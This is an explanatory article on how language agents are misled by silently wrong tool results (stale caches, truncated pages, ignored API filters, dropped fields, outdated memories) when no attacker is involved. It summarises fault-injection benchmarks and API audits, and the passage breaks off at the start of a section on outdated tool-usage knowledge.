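# Stale, partial and contradictory tool results: how language agents are misled when nobody is attacking them

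## What it means for a tool result to be wrong without an error

A language agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a web search, a database query or a booking system. Apart from its training data and the user's message, the model has only the information those tools return. Sometimes a tool call fails with an error, such as a timeout or a refused login. Other times the call succeeds and the reply looks normal, but the value it contains is out of date, incomplete or wrong. This happens without an attacker, and its causes and remedies differ from those of deliberately planted malicious outputs. Most of the evidence on how agents handle these failures comes from controlled experiments published in 2026.

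### The agent loop

The model itself only produces text. The software around it, known as the harness, does the rest. It hands the model the user's question and a list of tools, and the model writes a call: the name of a tool and the arguments for it. The harness runs the call and adds the tool result to the text the model reads next. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, a benchmark of e-commerce tasks, describe one turn of the loop formally. At step $t$ the agent looks at the user's query, the available tools and the history so far, $h_t$, and picks an action $a_t$. The environment returns a result $o_t$. Action and result then join the history:

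$$h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

The sign $\oplus$ means "append". This step appends the result $o_t$ whatever it contains, and nothing in the loop checks whether it is right. Every later action then depends on a history that includes it.

Suppose a user wants a store's total revenue. The agent calls a tool that reads the sales records, and the tool returns half of the rows with no notice that any are missing. The agent adds them up correctly and answers $32,000, but the true total is $48,750 (figures from Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026, *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*). If the agent then used its answer in a report or a budget, that document would be wrong too.

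### Kinds of wrong result

An explicit failure is a tool result that indicates the call failed, such as a timeout or a permission error. A silent error is a tool result that is plausible, well formed and free of any error signal, but wrong for the task. Whether a result is wrong in this sense depends on the task. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) counts a deviation as an error worth correcting only when it is large enough to make the final output worse. If a household robot has to fetch a tomato, an object detector that labels the tomato an apple makes the task fail, but mislabeling a loaf of bread does no harm.

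Three kinds of silent error come up again and again:

- A stale result is a value that was once correct and no longer is. An inventory tool returns this morning's stock count after the last item has sold.
- A partial result omits part of what the agent requested without saying so, like the half-read sales records.
- Contradictory results cannot all be true. A booking tool returns "success" for a changed flight, and the reservation record still shows the old one.

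Some silent errors fit none of these categories and are just wrong. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) gives the example of a tool that returns a believable amount attached to the wrong store.

Any of these errors can also be transient, meaning that it clears when the agent repeats the call, or persistent, meaning that it remains. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds its benchmark by crossing this division with the one between explicit and silent errors. The table applies both divisions to each kind of error, with invented examples.

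| | Transient | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit failure | A server times out once and answers on the next try | The agent lacks permission to read the file |
| Stale result | One server lags behind, and the next call reaches a current one | The tool reads from a copy that nobody refreshes |
| Partial result | A busy server cuts one reply short | A page limit cuts every reply at the same length |
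| Contradictory results | Two systems disagree until an update reaches both | Two databases hold different totals for the same store |

A re-query (calling the tool again to check a value) can help when a fault is transient, because the second call may return the right value. If the error is silent and persistent, the second call returns the same wrong value, which looks like confirmation. *When Tools Silently Lie* points out that if a test corrupts only one reply, an agent can get clean evidence through an ordinary retry, without being told to verify anything. Such a test can make advice to "double-check" look more effective than it is.

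### Errors that leave no trace in the response

Some silent errors contradict information the agent already has. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) gives two examples that a careful reader could catch: a fuel level higher than the tank can hold, and a list that has lost an item since the agent last saw it.

Other errors produce no visible contradiction. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes an agent that queries a catalogue's API (the interface through which programs request data) for the number of samples that meet two conditions. The documentation gives one filter a slightly wrong name, so the API ignores that filter and counts every sample that meets the other condition. The reply carries status code 200, the web's standard signal of success, and a believable number. Because the reply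 is consistent with itself, the agent can't find the fault by examining it, but further queries can reveal it. If the count stays the same when the agent removes the filter or changes its value, the filter probably did nothing. Dip and colleagues found faults of this general kind in 11 of the 15 public research APIs they probed.

Stale values are often invisible in the same way. Zhang and colleagues list seven types of silent error, including the reuse of an outdated value, but do not test that one. An agent would need earlier or dated evidence to recognise it, and the agent in their setup does not see any.

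A model can miss a silent error even when its reasoning is sound. If it receives half the sales rows and no row count to compare them with, it can't tell that the other half is missing. To detect the error, the model or someone else has to fetch evidence from outside the result, such as the expected row count.

He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, turned this point into a measurement. They define valid counterevidence as something visible to the agent that contradicts the wrong value and meets five conditions:

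- its source is at least as authoritative as the source of the wrong value;
- it concerns the same entity;
- it concerns the same state or request;
- the experimenter's tampering has not touched it;
- together with what the agent already knows about the task and tools, it is enough to refute the wrong value.

They then check whether the counterevidence arrived before the agent first used the affected fact, after it, or never. In 44 of their 1,191 faulted runs, which simulated retail and airline tasks, the agent relied on the wrong value and counterevidence appeared at some point. It appeared before first use in 17 of those runs and too late in the other 27. Only the 17 can count as cases where the agent used a wrong value despite evidence it already had. The agent still bears some responsibility in the other 27, since it chooses its own calls and could have looked sooner. But failing to look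 is a different problem from disregarding evidence it has seen, and probably needs a different fix.

### Fault injection and how researchers score it

In a live service, often nobody knows the correct value, so a silent error looks the same as a true answer. Researchers therefore introduce errors on purpose, a method called fault injection. A layer of software between the agent and its tools lets most calls through but alters the result of a chosen call before the agent reads it. *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing agents, works this way.

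The method is much older than language agents. Engineers of large web services deliberately cause failures in running systems to find weaknesses before customers do, a practice known as chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, January 2026) applies it to language agents, with a catalogue of production faults that includes timeouts, rate limits, truncated replies, stale caches and empty responses.

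A useful experiment needs a known right answer and a fault that occurs at a known point. Kaynar and colleagues give their agents real files, real databases and a local web server. Each of their 30 tasks has an answer that a machine can check, a specified call where the fault occurs, and an alternative route to the answer. They also run every task without a fault. Zhang and colleagues use tighter controls. They replay the same recorded history to every model up to a chosen point, then supply the correct value, a silent error or an explicit failure. The model continues freely from there, so any difference in outcome between the three versions is due to that one result or to chance variation between runs.

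An agent may never make the call the experimenter has rigged, so it never encounters the fault. This happened in 118 of the 2,100 faulted runs in Kaynar and colleagues' main experiment, and they kept those runs in their totals. Kraishan excluded 226 of 1,920 trials because the agent never made the rigged call.

The simplest score is the adoption rate, which *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song et al., 2026) defines as how often the agent's final answer uses the injected content when that content appears in a tool result. High adoption alone does not prove misplaced trust, since search tools are meant to supply what the model does not know. The paper therefore also reports the override rate, which is the adoption rate on questions the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. One test rewrote web search results to contain an answer that was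 once true or is easy to confuse with the true one. Across 14 models, the mean adoption rate was 68.0% and the mean override rate was 56.4%. On average, then, the agents used the wrong answer from the search results more than half the time even on questions they could answer correctly without searching.

Kaynar and colleagues instead sort final answers into correct answers, fabrications (which assert a wrong or unsupported value as fact) and honest failures (which give no result or report that the data could not be obtained). Across their four agents, 45.6% of answers were correct, 17.3% were fabrications and 37.1% were honest failures. "Fabrication" here implies no intent to deceive, so the agent that summed half of the sales rows counts as fabricating. The distinction matters to the person who receives the answer, who can act on "the data is unavailable" but cannot tell 32,000 from a real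 total. Grading this way is also fairly reliable. Two language models acting as judges agreed on 94% of runs, compared with 67% when sorting the same runs into finer types of behaviour.

Recovery is the least consistently defined of the measures, so recovery rates from different papers should not be compared directly. Zhu and colleagues count an agent as recovered if, after encountering the fault, it retries successfully, finds another route, or correctly gives up when no route exists. Kraishan counts a run as recovered if it leaves the simulated environment in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time, so the 60.4% that Kraishan reports under silent errors is hardly a drop. Kraishan's measure also misses wrong values that an agent repeats to the user without acting on them.

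### The broken calculator

Sun and colleagues conducted the first systematic study of silent tool errors. They generated 300 arithmetic problems, each with three whole numbers and two operations, and gave five models each problem and a calculator's output in a prompt. In the broken condition, they altered the output in one of three ways. For (2 + 3) × 5, which equals 25, the calculator might return 21 (a changed digit), 205 (a changed magnitude) or −25 (a flipped sign).

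When the calculator returned wrong answers, accuracy fell as much as 47% below what the same models achieved with no calculator. The models tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it.

Sun and colleagues then tried warnings. The simplest was a two-sentence disclaimer that the tool can give incorrect answers and that the model should verify them. Others added a confidence score for the tool's output or a list of things to check, such as the answer's sign and magnitude. The disclaimer raised GPT-3.5 from 23% to 53% correct, and from 46% to 81% when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Without the reasoning step, GPT-4 rose from 76% to 82%, while Command-R, a smaller model from Cohere, did not benefit (16% before, 14% after).

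The models also did an easier task, in which they only had to accept or reject the calculator's output, and half the outputs were correct. With no warning, GPT-3.5 judged 79% of outputs correctly, though it had produced the right answer to only 23% of the problems with a broken calculator. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because guessing would score 50% on the accept-or-reject task, but spotting a bad value seems to be easier than replacing it. Rejections rose much more with the number of characters the error had changed than with the size of the numerical mistake.

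The second setting was less artificial. In ALFRED, a simulated household in which an agent follows spoken-style instructions, Sun and colleagues collected natural mistakes from an object detector and a planner that picks the next movement. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro saw the image and the state of the task and had to accept or reject each output. They were scored by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 100. On the planner, step-by-step reasoning combined with a checklist raised GPT-4o's score from 43 to 60 and Gemini's from 49 to 65. On the detector, scores stayed between 56 and 69, and warnings barely changed them. The samples were small, with 490 planner cases and 214 detector cases.

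All of these models are old now, but several 2026 studies found the same weakness in newer ones. Yang and colleagues ran their search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, and each adopted the wrong answer roughly half the time. Kraishan tested six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families and found that agents treated an explicit failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a silent error as one in 58.8%. The agents also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so they detect silent errors less reliably than the 58.8% suggests.

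It is less clear whether a warning still helps. Zhu and colleagues told their agents that tools might fail and outlined ways to recover. Overall scores rose for all nine models, by 1.5 to 20.8 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the most, and its success rate under transient silent errors rose from 6.75% to 43.25%, compared with 71.25% when its tools worked. Kraishan added one line asking two Claude models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, but their detection of silent errors did not improve (60.6% without the line, 59.6% with it). Kraishan's suggested explanation is that the models in the 2024 study judged a single output on request, while an agent has to notice the anomaly while carrying out a plan. That may be right, but the longer prompt used by Zhu and colleagues did help agents in mid-task, so the wording of the warning may matter as much as its timing.

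## How working services come to return wrong results

A tool result usually passes through several programs, often maintained by different people, before the model reads it. A question about a gene might go first to a wrapper, a small program that turns the agent's tool call into an API request. The API then queries an index and a database, and the answer returns by the same route. Each step can lose or change information without raising an error.

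Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited this route for biology databases that agents reach through ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools. They define a silent failure by three conditions:

- the tool call appears successful;
- the information it returns is incomplete, transformed, ambiguous or otherwise insufficient for the task;
- nothing adequately discloses the limitation to the agent or the user.

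This is a little broader than a silent error, since it includes a correct value that has lost a necessary qualifier, such as its unit. Singh and colleagues list seven places where the loss can happen: one in the database, two in the API, two in the wrapper and two in the agent. The API and the wrapper can each lack a feature entirely or offer only part of it. The agent may be unable to use a good result or may misread it.

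Researchers confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases across 15 databases. Of these failures, 52 were in the API and 25 in the wrapper. A language model proposed the cases, and two of the researchers re-ran the tests by hand. Every case started from a suspected fault, so 91 out of 198 isn't a failure rate.

### Source records, caches and indexes

Some errors are already in the database. AMPSphere, a catalogue of antimicrobial peptides, lists "Progenomes" as a habitat alongside real ones such as the human gut, although Progenomes is a genome database. ChIP-Atlas, which records where proteins bind to DNA, files phospho-SMAD3, a chemically modified form of the protein SMAD3, under plain SMAD3. An agent that asks about the modified form receives genuine records that do not indicate which form they describe.

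Many services do not read the source record for every request. They may answer from a cache, which stores earlier answers to save work, or from a search index, which is built from the records and can lag behind them until the service updates it. In either case, the agent receives a well-formed value that may be out of date, often without a date attached.

An index can also be incomplete. Large databases split their records into parts called shards, and if one shard is slow to answer, a service may return a total that covers only the others. Dip and colleagues built this fault into a test catalogue, along with an index that loses entries, and ran 36 counting tasks against each fault with no model involved. The slow shard made 20 of the 36 counts wrong, and the faulty index made 35 wrong. They did not look for either fault in live services, so these results don't show how common the faults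 are.

### How an API interprets the request

The evidence from live services is much better for requests that an API misinterprets. Dip and colleagues sent each of 15 public research APIs an unfiltered query, a correctly filtered query, and two or three queries with a plausible but wrong filter name.

One probe used the gene database of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). To restrict a search to human genes, a user has to write `human[orgn]` inside the search term. Someone who doesn't know this syntax might reasonably add a separate parameter, `organism=human`. The three requests gave these counts:

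1. With no restriction on species, the search matched 37,885 records.
2. With `human[orgn]` in the search term, it matched 1,567.
3. With `organism=human`, it matched 37,885 again, with status code 200 and no warning.

The third count equals the first, so the server ignored the parameter. An agent that sends only the third request sees just the number 37,885, which is 24 times too large.

Ten of the 15 APIs returned the unfiltered count for at least one wrong name. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, had the worst overcount, returning 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number. The other five APIs rejected the unknown names with an error.

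Dip and colleagues also mistyped the value of a valid filter, such as a year, and requested more records per page than the API allows. Three APIs silently dropped the filter with the mistyped value. Six of the 14 APIs they could test for page size returned fewer records than requested, without an error. The table shows five of the 15 APIs.

| API | Wrong filter name | Mistyped filter value | Page size above the limit |
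|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (wildlife sightings) | Ignored | Ignored | Cut short |
| Europe PMC (life-science papers) | Ignored | Ignored | Rejected |
| NCBI gene | Ignored | Applied as typed | Allowed |
| ClinicalTrials.gov | Rejected | Rejected | Cut short |
| Crossref (publication records) | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

An API that rejects one kind of bad request can still mishandle another without reporting an error. ClinicalTrials.gov rejects unknown filters but silently cuts pages short, which brings the number of APIs with at least one silent fault to 11. The size of the error also varies widely. On iNaturalist, mistyped values inflated the counts by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.5, which few readers would find suspicious.

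Commercial services behave similarly. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four requests to one people-search API, changing only how they wrote the job level and company size. All four returned status 200 and no error.

| Job level | Company size | Results |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

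The API uses the term `vp` and expects a comma in the company-size range. The synonym `vice_president` produced an empty result, which suggests that companies of that size have no vice presidents. The hyphen made the server discard the size filter, so it returned people from companies of every size. Li and colleagues consider the discarded filter more dangerous because an empty result at least looks odd.

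They automated this comparison. For each parameter they made a base call without it, a call with a valid value, and a call with an altered value of the sort a language model might write. They then classified the altered call:

- if the API rejects it, that is an honest error;
- if its results match those of the valid value, the server handled the variant correctly;
- if it returns nothing where the valid value returned something, it is a silent empty result;
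- if its results match the base call, the server dropped the parameter;
- otherwise the server gave the value some other meaning.

The strongest predictor of an explicit error was whether the API's publisher had stated the accepted values in a form that software can enforce. Many APIs come with a schema, a machine-readable description of their parameters. A schema can state a rule in enforceable form, such as a list of allowed values, or only in prose. Across 27 vendors, excluding variants that the server handled correctly, all 111 altered calls that broke a machine-readable rule got an explicit error, while 44 of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose failed silently.

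Li and colleagues reached the vendors through Monid, an intermediary that checks each request against the schema before forwarding it. Monid's check produced 110 of the 111 honest errors, so those requests never reached the vendors. An agent that calls a vendor directly, without such a check, might well get a silent failure instead. The result still shows that software can catch a bad value automatically only if the rule is in the schema and not just in prose. Monid's errors also named the legal values, which an agent can use to correct its call, while all 14 rejections from vendors contained only the words "Invalid input: HTTP 400".

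Most schemas leave little for software to check. In 2,501 public API descriptions, Li and colleagues found an enforceable rule for only 15.2% of 721,320 parameters, and 40.1% of the descriptions had at least one rule that appeared only in prose. Many of the other parameters accept any text, so a missing rule isn't always a problem. Accepted terms were listed only in prose for 0.3% of parameters in this collection, compared with 2.4% of those available through Monid.

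### Why APIs tolerate unknown parameters

Ignoring an unknown parameter is often a deliberate choice. HL7, the organisation behind the FHIR standard for exchanging health records, recommends that servers generally do so, partly because software between the client (the program making the request) and the server may add parameters that the client doesn't control. A server that rejected them would refuse otherwise fine requests.

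Strictness can also break programs that people already rely on. The article *disallow unknown fields* describes a customer whose program sent `expires` where the API expected `expires_in`. The mistake became apparent only when the API's developers turned on strict checking, and they kept accepting the wrong name while they waited for the customer to fix it. Engineers often justify this tolerance with Postel's rule, which is to be liberal in what you accept and conservative in what you send.

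HL7's other reason is that the client can find out which parameters the server used. A FHIR search reply must list them in a web address called the "self link", which the standard requires applications to check where necessary. A program that finds a filter missing can then apply the filter itself or warn its user.

This arrangement suits a programmer who writes a query once, checks the results, and then reuses it for years. Agents often write a new, untested query for each task. A self link helps an agent only if the harness passes it on and the model compares it with the request. Dip and colleagues found no warning in any of the ten research APIs that ignored a wrong filter name.

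Some implementers object to the practice even for conventional software. In *When an invalid query parameter variable is attempted* (2020), a developer discussion on FHIR Chat, Chris Moesel called it dangerous, at least in healthcare. A FHIR client can ask for strict handling, which means the server returns an error for any parameter it does not support, but the server may ignore that preference. Henket (2019), in *Handling of HTTP Prefer*, pointed out that the client then can't count on the server interpreting its request as intended. Strict handling is workable, though, since the LinuxForHealth FHIR server uses it by default.

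A server that rejects unrecognised search parameters cannot do so if an intermediary removes them first. Redox (2024), a company that relays health-data requests, announced that it would stop removing search parameters it did not recognise. Until then, servers behind Redox never received those parameters.

### Page limits

Even when the API applies every filter correctly, it may return only part of the answer. Most APIs limit how many records they send at once, so the client has to request further pages. Every record the agent sees is genuine and relevant, so none looks wrong.

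Singh and colleagues found that EMDB, an archive of microscope images of molecules with more than 61,000 entries, returns at most 1,000 rows per search, so a broad search loses most of its matches. This does little harm to someone who knows about the limit, but an agent that describes the first 1,000 records as "the records" falsely tells the user that the list is complete. Singh and colleagues call this silent amplification, in which a mild limitation at an early step becomes a more serious error when the agent treats the output as complete evidence.

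The idea extends to lost meaning as well as lost records. ChIP-Atlas gives each region of DNA a score, computed as

$$\text{score} = -10 \log_{10} q$$

where $q$ is a measure of statistical significance (smaller is stronger). A score of 500 therefore means $q = 10^{-50}$. The agent in the audit took 500 for a raw count. The score was correct and the formula was in the documentation, but the result did not include the formula.

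### Wrappers and harnesses

The wrapper that connects an API to a model can drop parts of a complete reply before the model sees it. The API for BV-BRC, a database of bacterial and viral genomes, returns estimates of how complete and how contaminated each genome is, but the ToolUniverse wrapper leaves them out. The agent sees an ordinary genome record and can't tell a good genome from a poor one.

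General-purpose software can lose data in similar ways. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for describing and calling tools. *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks* (2026) cites a developer's August 2025 report that an adapter for LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, ignored the `structuredContent` field in tool results. With such an adapter, the model never receives a value that appears only in that field.

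Harnesses also shorten long outputs, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Some single replies in the ToolUniverse audit were nearly as large as the agent's entire limit. In Dip and colleagues' experiment, the harness showed the agent the first 1,500 characters of each reply, but Zenodo, ChEMBL and DataCite put the total count after the list of records. Dip and colleagues moved the total to the front for these three APIs, because otherwise the agent could have received the start of a list without the total it had asked for.

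### Documentation

An agent reads a description of each tool before calling it but can't inspect the code that will run. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) calls this a "visibility gap."

Dip and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong description by changing one filter name in the documentation of nine live APIs. Seven open-weight models answered 92.1% of counting questions correctly with the correct documentation, and gave a wrong count 89.8% of the time with the altered version. For three newer GPT-5.6 models, the figures were 100% and 57.8%. The APIs themselves did not change, so the models' ability to write a correct query depended heavily on the documentation.

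Wrong documentation is common, at least among MCP tools. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found 3,449 cases in which a parameter's description did not match the schema or the code. Another 3,093 had no description of what the tool returns. Larger providers make mistakes too. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) tested request fields at several language model providers and reports four contradictions between documented and actual behaviour. In one, the output was 39 times the documented hard limit on length.

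No one yet knows how often deployed agents meet any of these faults. Dip and colleagues chose their wrong filter names in advance, and the 92.1% suggests that agents with accurate documentation seldom make such mistakes on simple questions. Li and colleagues tested cheap, read-only services available through Monid, the company they work for, and Singh and colleagues set out to reproduce suspected faults. Estimating a rate would require records of ordinary agent use with independently checked answers, which none of the three audits had.

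Documentation can also mislead by being incomplete. In a study by Li and colleagues, one API's department filter was described as "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'", which names only one of the 18 accepted terms. They asked twelve models, in ordinary English, to find engineers, human-resources staff and other groups. None of the 88 attempts used an accepted term, and the API returned nothing. For two filters whose descriptions listed every accepted term, only 9 of 178 attempts failed silently. Listing the department terms explicitly in the schema cut the failures from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89.

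Retrying did not help the models, because the accepted terms were hard to guess. The term for information-security staff was `it`, but the models tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec". One model looking for engineers removed the filter and got 42,619,384 rows. In 41% of the 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the model told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% it gave an invented figure.

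A description that looks complete can cause a different error. Another API described a car's condition as "used or new", though it also accepts `cpo`, for certified pre-owned. When Li and colleagues asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for `used` in all 23 attempts and got plausible listings of the wrong cars. They call this a semantic downgrade, because the agent weakens the request to fit the terms it has read. Their automated comparison can't detect it, because the API answered the request correctly and only someone who knows what the user wanted can see the mistake.

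## Stale results

An agent can end up acting on a stale result in three ways. Take an invented travel agent that works with an air fare of $240:

- **The tool returns an old value.** The fare has already risen to $310, but the tool reads from a cache that the service filled an hour ago.
- **The agent reuses a result that was right when it fetched it.** The fare was $240 in the morning. When the user asks again in the afternoon, the agent answers from its history without calling the tool.
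- **The world changes between the agent's check and its action.** The agent fetches the correct fare, and the airline raises it while the agent is entering the passengers' names.

An agent that is reusing an old result can correct it by calling the tool again, but this doesn't help if the tool still reads from the old cache. It helps only partly if the value can change again before the agent acts, as when a fare changes before the agent pays.

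### Why a stale value looks fresh

A stale value was once correct, so often only the date of the value itself can reveal the problem. If a server instead stamps each reply with the sending time, an hour-old fare arrives with a timestamp from one second ago.

An agent may present an old figure as current even when the tool's result includes the correct date. In one *AgentCheck* test, the user asked for the most recent figure for India's population. The workbench replaced the tool's 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census count of 1,210,569,573, and the year in the result was the only sign of its age. Three of the five agents tested presented the census count as current, and the other two gave the 2024 figure. One of the three wrote that the current population was about 1.21 billion "based on the 2011 census", so it had read the date but had not treated it as a reason for doubt.

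The test suite has ten scenarios with stale data, and an agent passes if it points out that the value may be out of date. The five agents each passed between four and six of these scenarios, but four of the five passed all ten timeout scenarios.

The fifth agent, built on Llama 3.3 70B, passed only three of the ten timeout scenarios, but it passed all ten with a wrapper that retried failed calls. On stale data it passed three or four scenarios whether it had the retry wrapper, a check on the reply's structure, a filter for malicious instructions, or all of them together. A retry wrapper repeats a call when it detects an error, and a stale reply doesn't contain one. Ten scenarios per fault is a small sample, and *AgentCheck* presents its findings as a hypothesis.

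### When to fetch a value again

Calling a tool before every step would keep values fresher, but each call takes time and may cost money. A simple model shows when another call is worth it. Suppose a value changes at random moments, at an average rate of $r$ changes per hour. The probability that it has changed within $t$ hours is

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-rt}$$

Let $L$ be the loss from acting on an outdated value and $c$ the cost of another call, in the same units. The agent should re-query when the expected loss exceeds the cost of the call:

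$$L\,(1 - e^{-rt}) > c$$

Solving for $t$ gives the age at which the value needs refreshing:

$$t^* = -\frac{1}{r}\ln\left(1 - \frac{c}{L}\right)$$

In an invented example, a value changes once every 4 hours on average, so $r = 0.25$. Acting on an outdated value costs 50, and a call costs 1. A re-query is worthwhile once the chance of a change exceeds 1/50, or 2%, which happens after $-4 \ln 0.98 \approx 0.081$ hours, or about 5 minutes. This is much shorter than the 4-hour average because acting on an outdated value costs 50 times as much as checking. The table uses other invented numbers.

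| Average time between changes | Loss | Cost of a call | Refresh after about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 50 | 1 | 5 minutes |
| 4 hours | 5 | 1 | 54 minutes |
| 1 year | 50 | 1 | 7 days |
| 4 hours | 1 | 1 | Never |

The rule assumes that changes are equally likely at any hour, which isn't true of a price that staff update every morning. It also assumes that the age $t$ is measured from the last moment the value was known to be correct at its source, but an agent usually knows only when it received the value. Finally, it assumes that the new call returns the current value.

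### When the second call reads the same cache

That last assumption fails if the tool reads from a cache that has not refreshed. Let $q$ be the probability that a second call reaches current data. The rule becomes

$$q\,L\,(1 - e^{-rt}) > c$$

If $q$ is zero, another call is never worth making, however old the value is. If one call in ten gets past the cache, the refresh age in the first example rises from 5 minutes to 54.

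Repeating a query can also make the agent overconfident if the answer comes from a cache. Suppose the cache in the example refreshes once an hour. Just before a refresh, the cached value has a 22% chance of being out of date, for an expected loss of 11. If the agent calls again at that point, it gets the same value and may treat it as fresh, although the risk hasn't changed. To reduce the risk, the agent needs a source that doesn't depend on the cache, a request that bypasses it, or a timestamp showing how old the value is.

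### Reusing an earlier result

If the tool itself is up to date, the agent only has to judge when an earlier result has become too old. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested this judgement in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* with TicToc, a dataset of 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, which range from archives that rarely change to stock prices that change within seconds. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling a tool again. For example, a user who booked a flight earlier might ask whether the booking still holds.

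Every conversation has three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. The gap lengths depend on how quickly the information in each scenario changes. At least five people judged whether the agent should answer directly or call a tool, and Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference.

The score is the average of two rates: how often the model called a tool when people wanted it to, and how often it answered directly when people preferred that. A model that always calls a tool scores 50%, and so does a model that never calls one.

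Without timestamps, the models had no way to tell how much time had passed, and the best of the 18 scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Most models made more tool calls when they had timestamps, whether or not people wanted one.

Stating the elapsed time directly helped little, so subtracting one timestamp from another doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. The models also made more tool calls in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models may judge a result's age by the number of turns since it arrived.

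The models' reasoning often didn't take time into account. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' written reasoning traces mentioned timestamps, and 9% to 16% contained words such as "date" or "hour". A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. A longer prompt with worked examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little for most of the others. Training on the human preferences produced large gains in open models with up to 8 billion parameters.

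A timestamp supplies only $t$ in the rule, so the model still has to estimate how fast the value changes and how much harm a mistake would do. The human judgements are an imperfect standard, because people said what they would prefer and nobody measured actual losses. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

### Stale memory

Many agents keep notes from one session to the next. A stored note works like a cached tool result, except that it may be months old when the agent uses it and usually has no expiry date.

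A note can go out of date because time passes or because the user later says something that makes it wrong. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, a 2026 study of conversations resumed after a break, contrasts its own setting, in which only time passes, with benchmarks in which new messages invalidate old records.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies new messages that make an old record outdated without mentioning it. In its main example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day, then months later says they broke a leg playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant planning the user's commute should now rule it out.

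Chao and colleagues wrote 400 such scenarios with the help of a language model, and human experts reviewed them. They placed the two messages in long histories of unrelated conversations and asked three kinds of question:

- whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work;
- a request that wrongly assumes it does, such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user "rides every day";
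- a request that depends on the current situation but mentions neither message, such as a commute plan for this week.

The best model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often accepted outdated assumptions in requests and had trouble when a change in one fact undermined another.

Some of the scenarios are open to dispute. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion that dry heat has driven indoors and into a boot. The model is expected to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday, so keeping the old belief may just be caution.

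Better search doesn't solve the problem. Many memory systems retrieve the notes closest in meaning to the current request, and a note about cycling closely matches a question about commuting. *PACMI* (2026), which proposes a system for managing stale memories, points out that a memory can be out of date and still highly relevant.

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) measures how different memory designs affect what an agent does. In its hardest tasks, a user gives the agent a fact in one session and changes it in a later one. For example, the user and the agent agree on a refund and later revise the amount. The agent then has to issue the refund in another session, and succeeds only if it uses the latest amount. The table gives success rates on these tasks as ranges over three domains: customer support, IT operations and personal assistance.

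| Memory design | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the closest notes | 30–95% | 45–70% | 37–70% |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 100% | 90–100% | 80–100% |
| Fact store that overwrites old values | 70–100% | 90–100% | 90–93% |
| Full transcript of all sessions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without memory, the success rate was at most 5%. The search returned the old and new values together, with nothing to show which was newer. A full transcript preserves the order of events, while summaries and fact stores tend to keep only the latest value. The success rate with search was also erratic, at 45%, 90% and 75% in three repeats of the customer support tasks with GPT-4.1 mini.

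In an earlier round with GPT-4.1 mini, the search returned the correct latest value in 55 test sessions, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. The true count may be somewhat higher than 30, because the automatic check sometimes missed values that the agent had reformatted.

An agent can score low without using a stale value. Given the full transcript, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in only 75% of the customer support tasks. It quoted the revised refund but sometimes declined to pay it, because the only evidence for the new amount was the user's claim. Mishra and Mishra note that this may be the right behaviour for a real support agent.

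Overwriting old values also has a drawback, because an agent may still need them. After a customer moves, the next parcel should go to the new address, but the agent needs the old one to answer a question about where the last parcel went. *PACMI* therefore proposes keeping old memories, marking whether they are still valid, and re-examining any other memories that depend on them.

### Outdated knowledge of how to use a tool

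Agents also remember how to call their tools, and this knowledge goes stale when a service changes its interface. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a small calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, a calendar field was called `attendees` in one version and `guests` in the other. The services ignored unrecognised fields but still replied that they had accepted the request, as many real APIs do.

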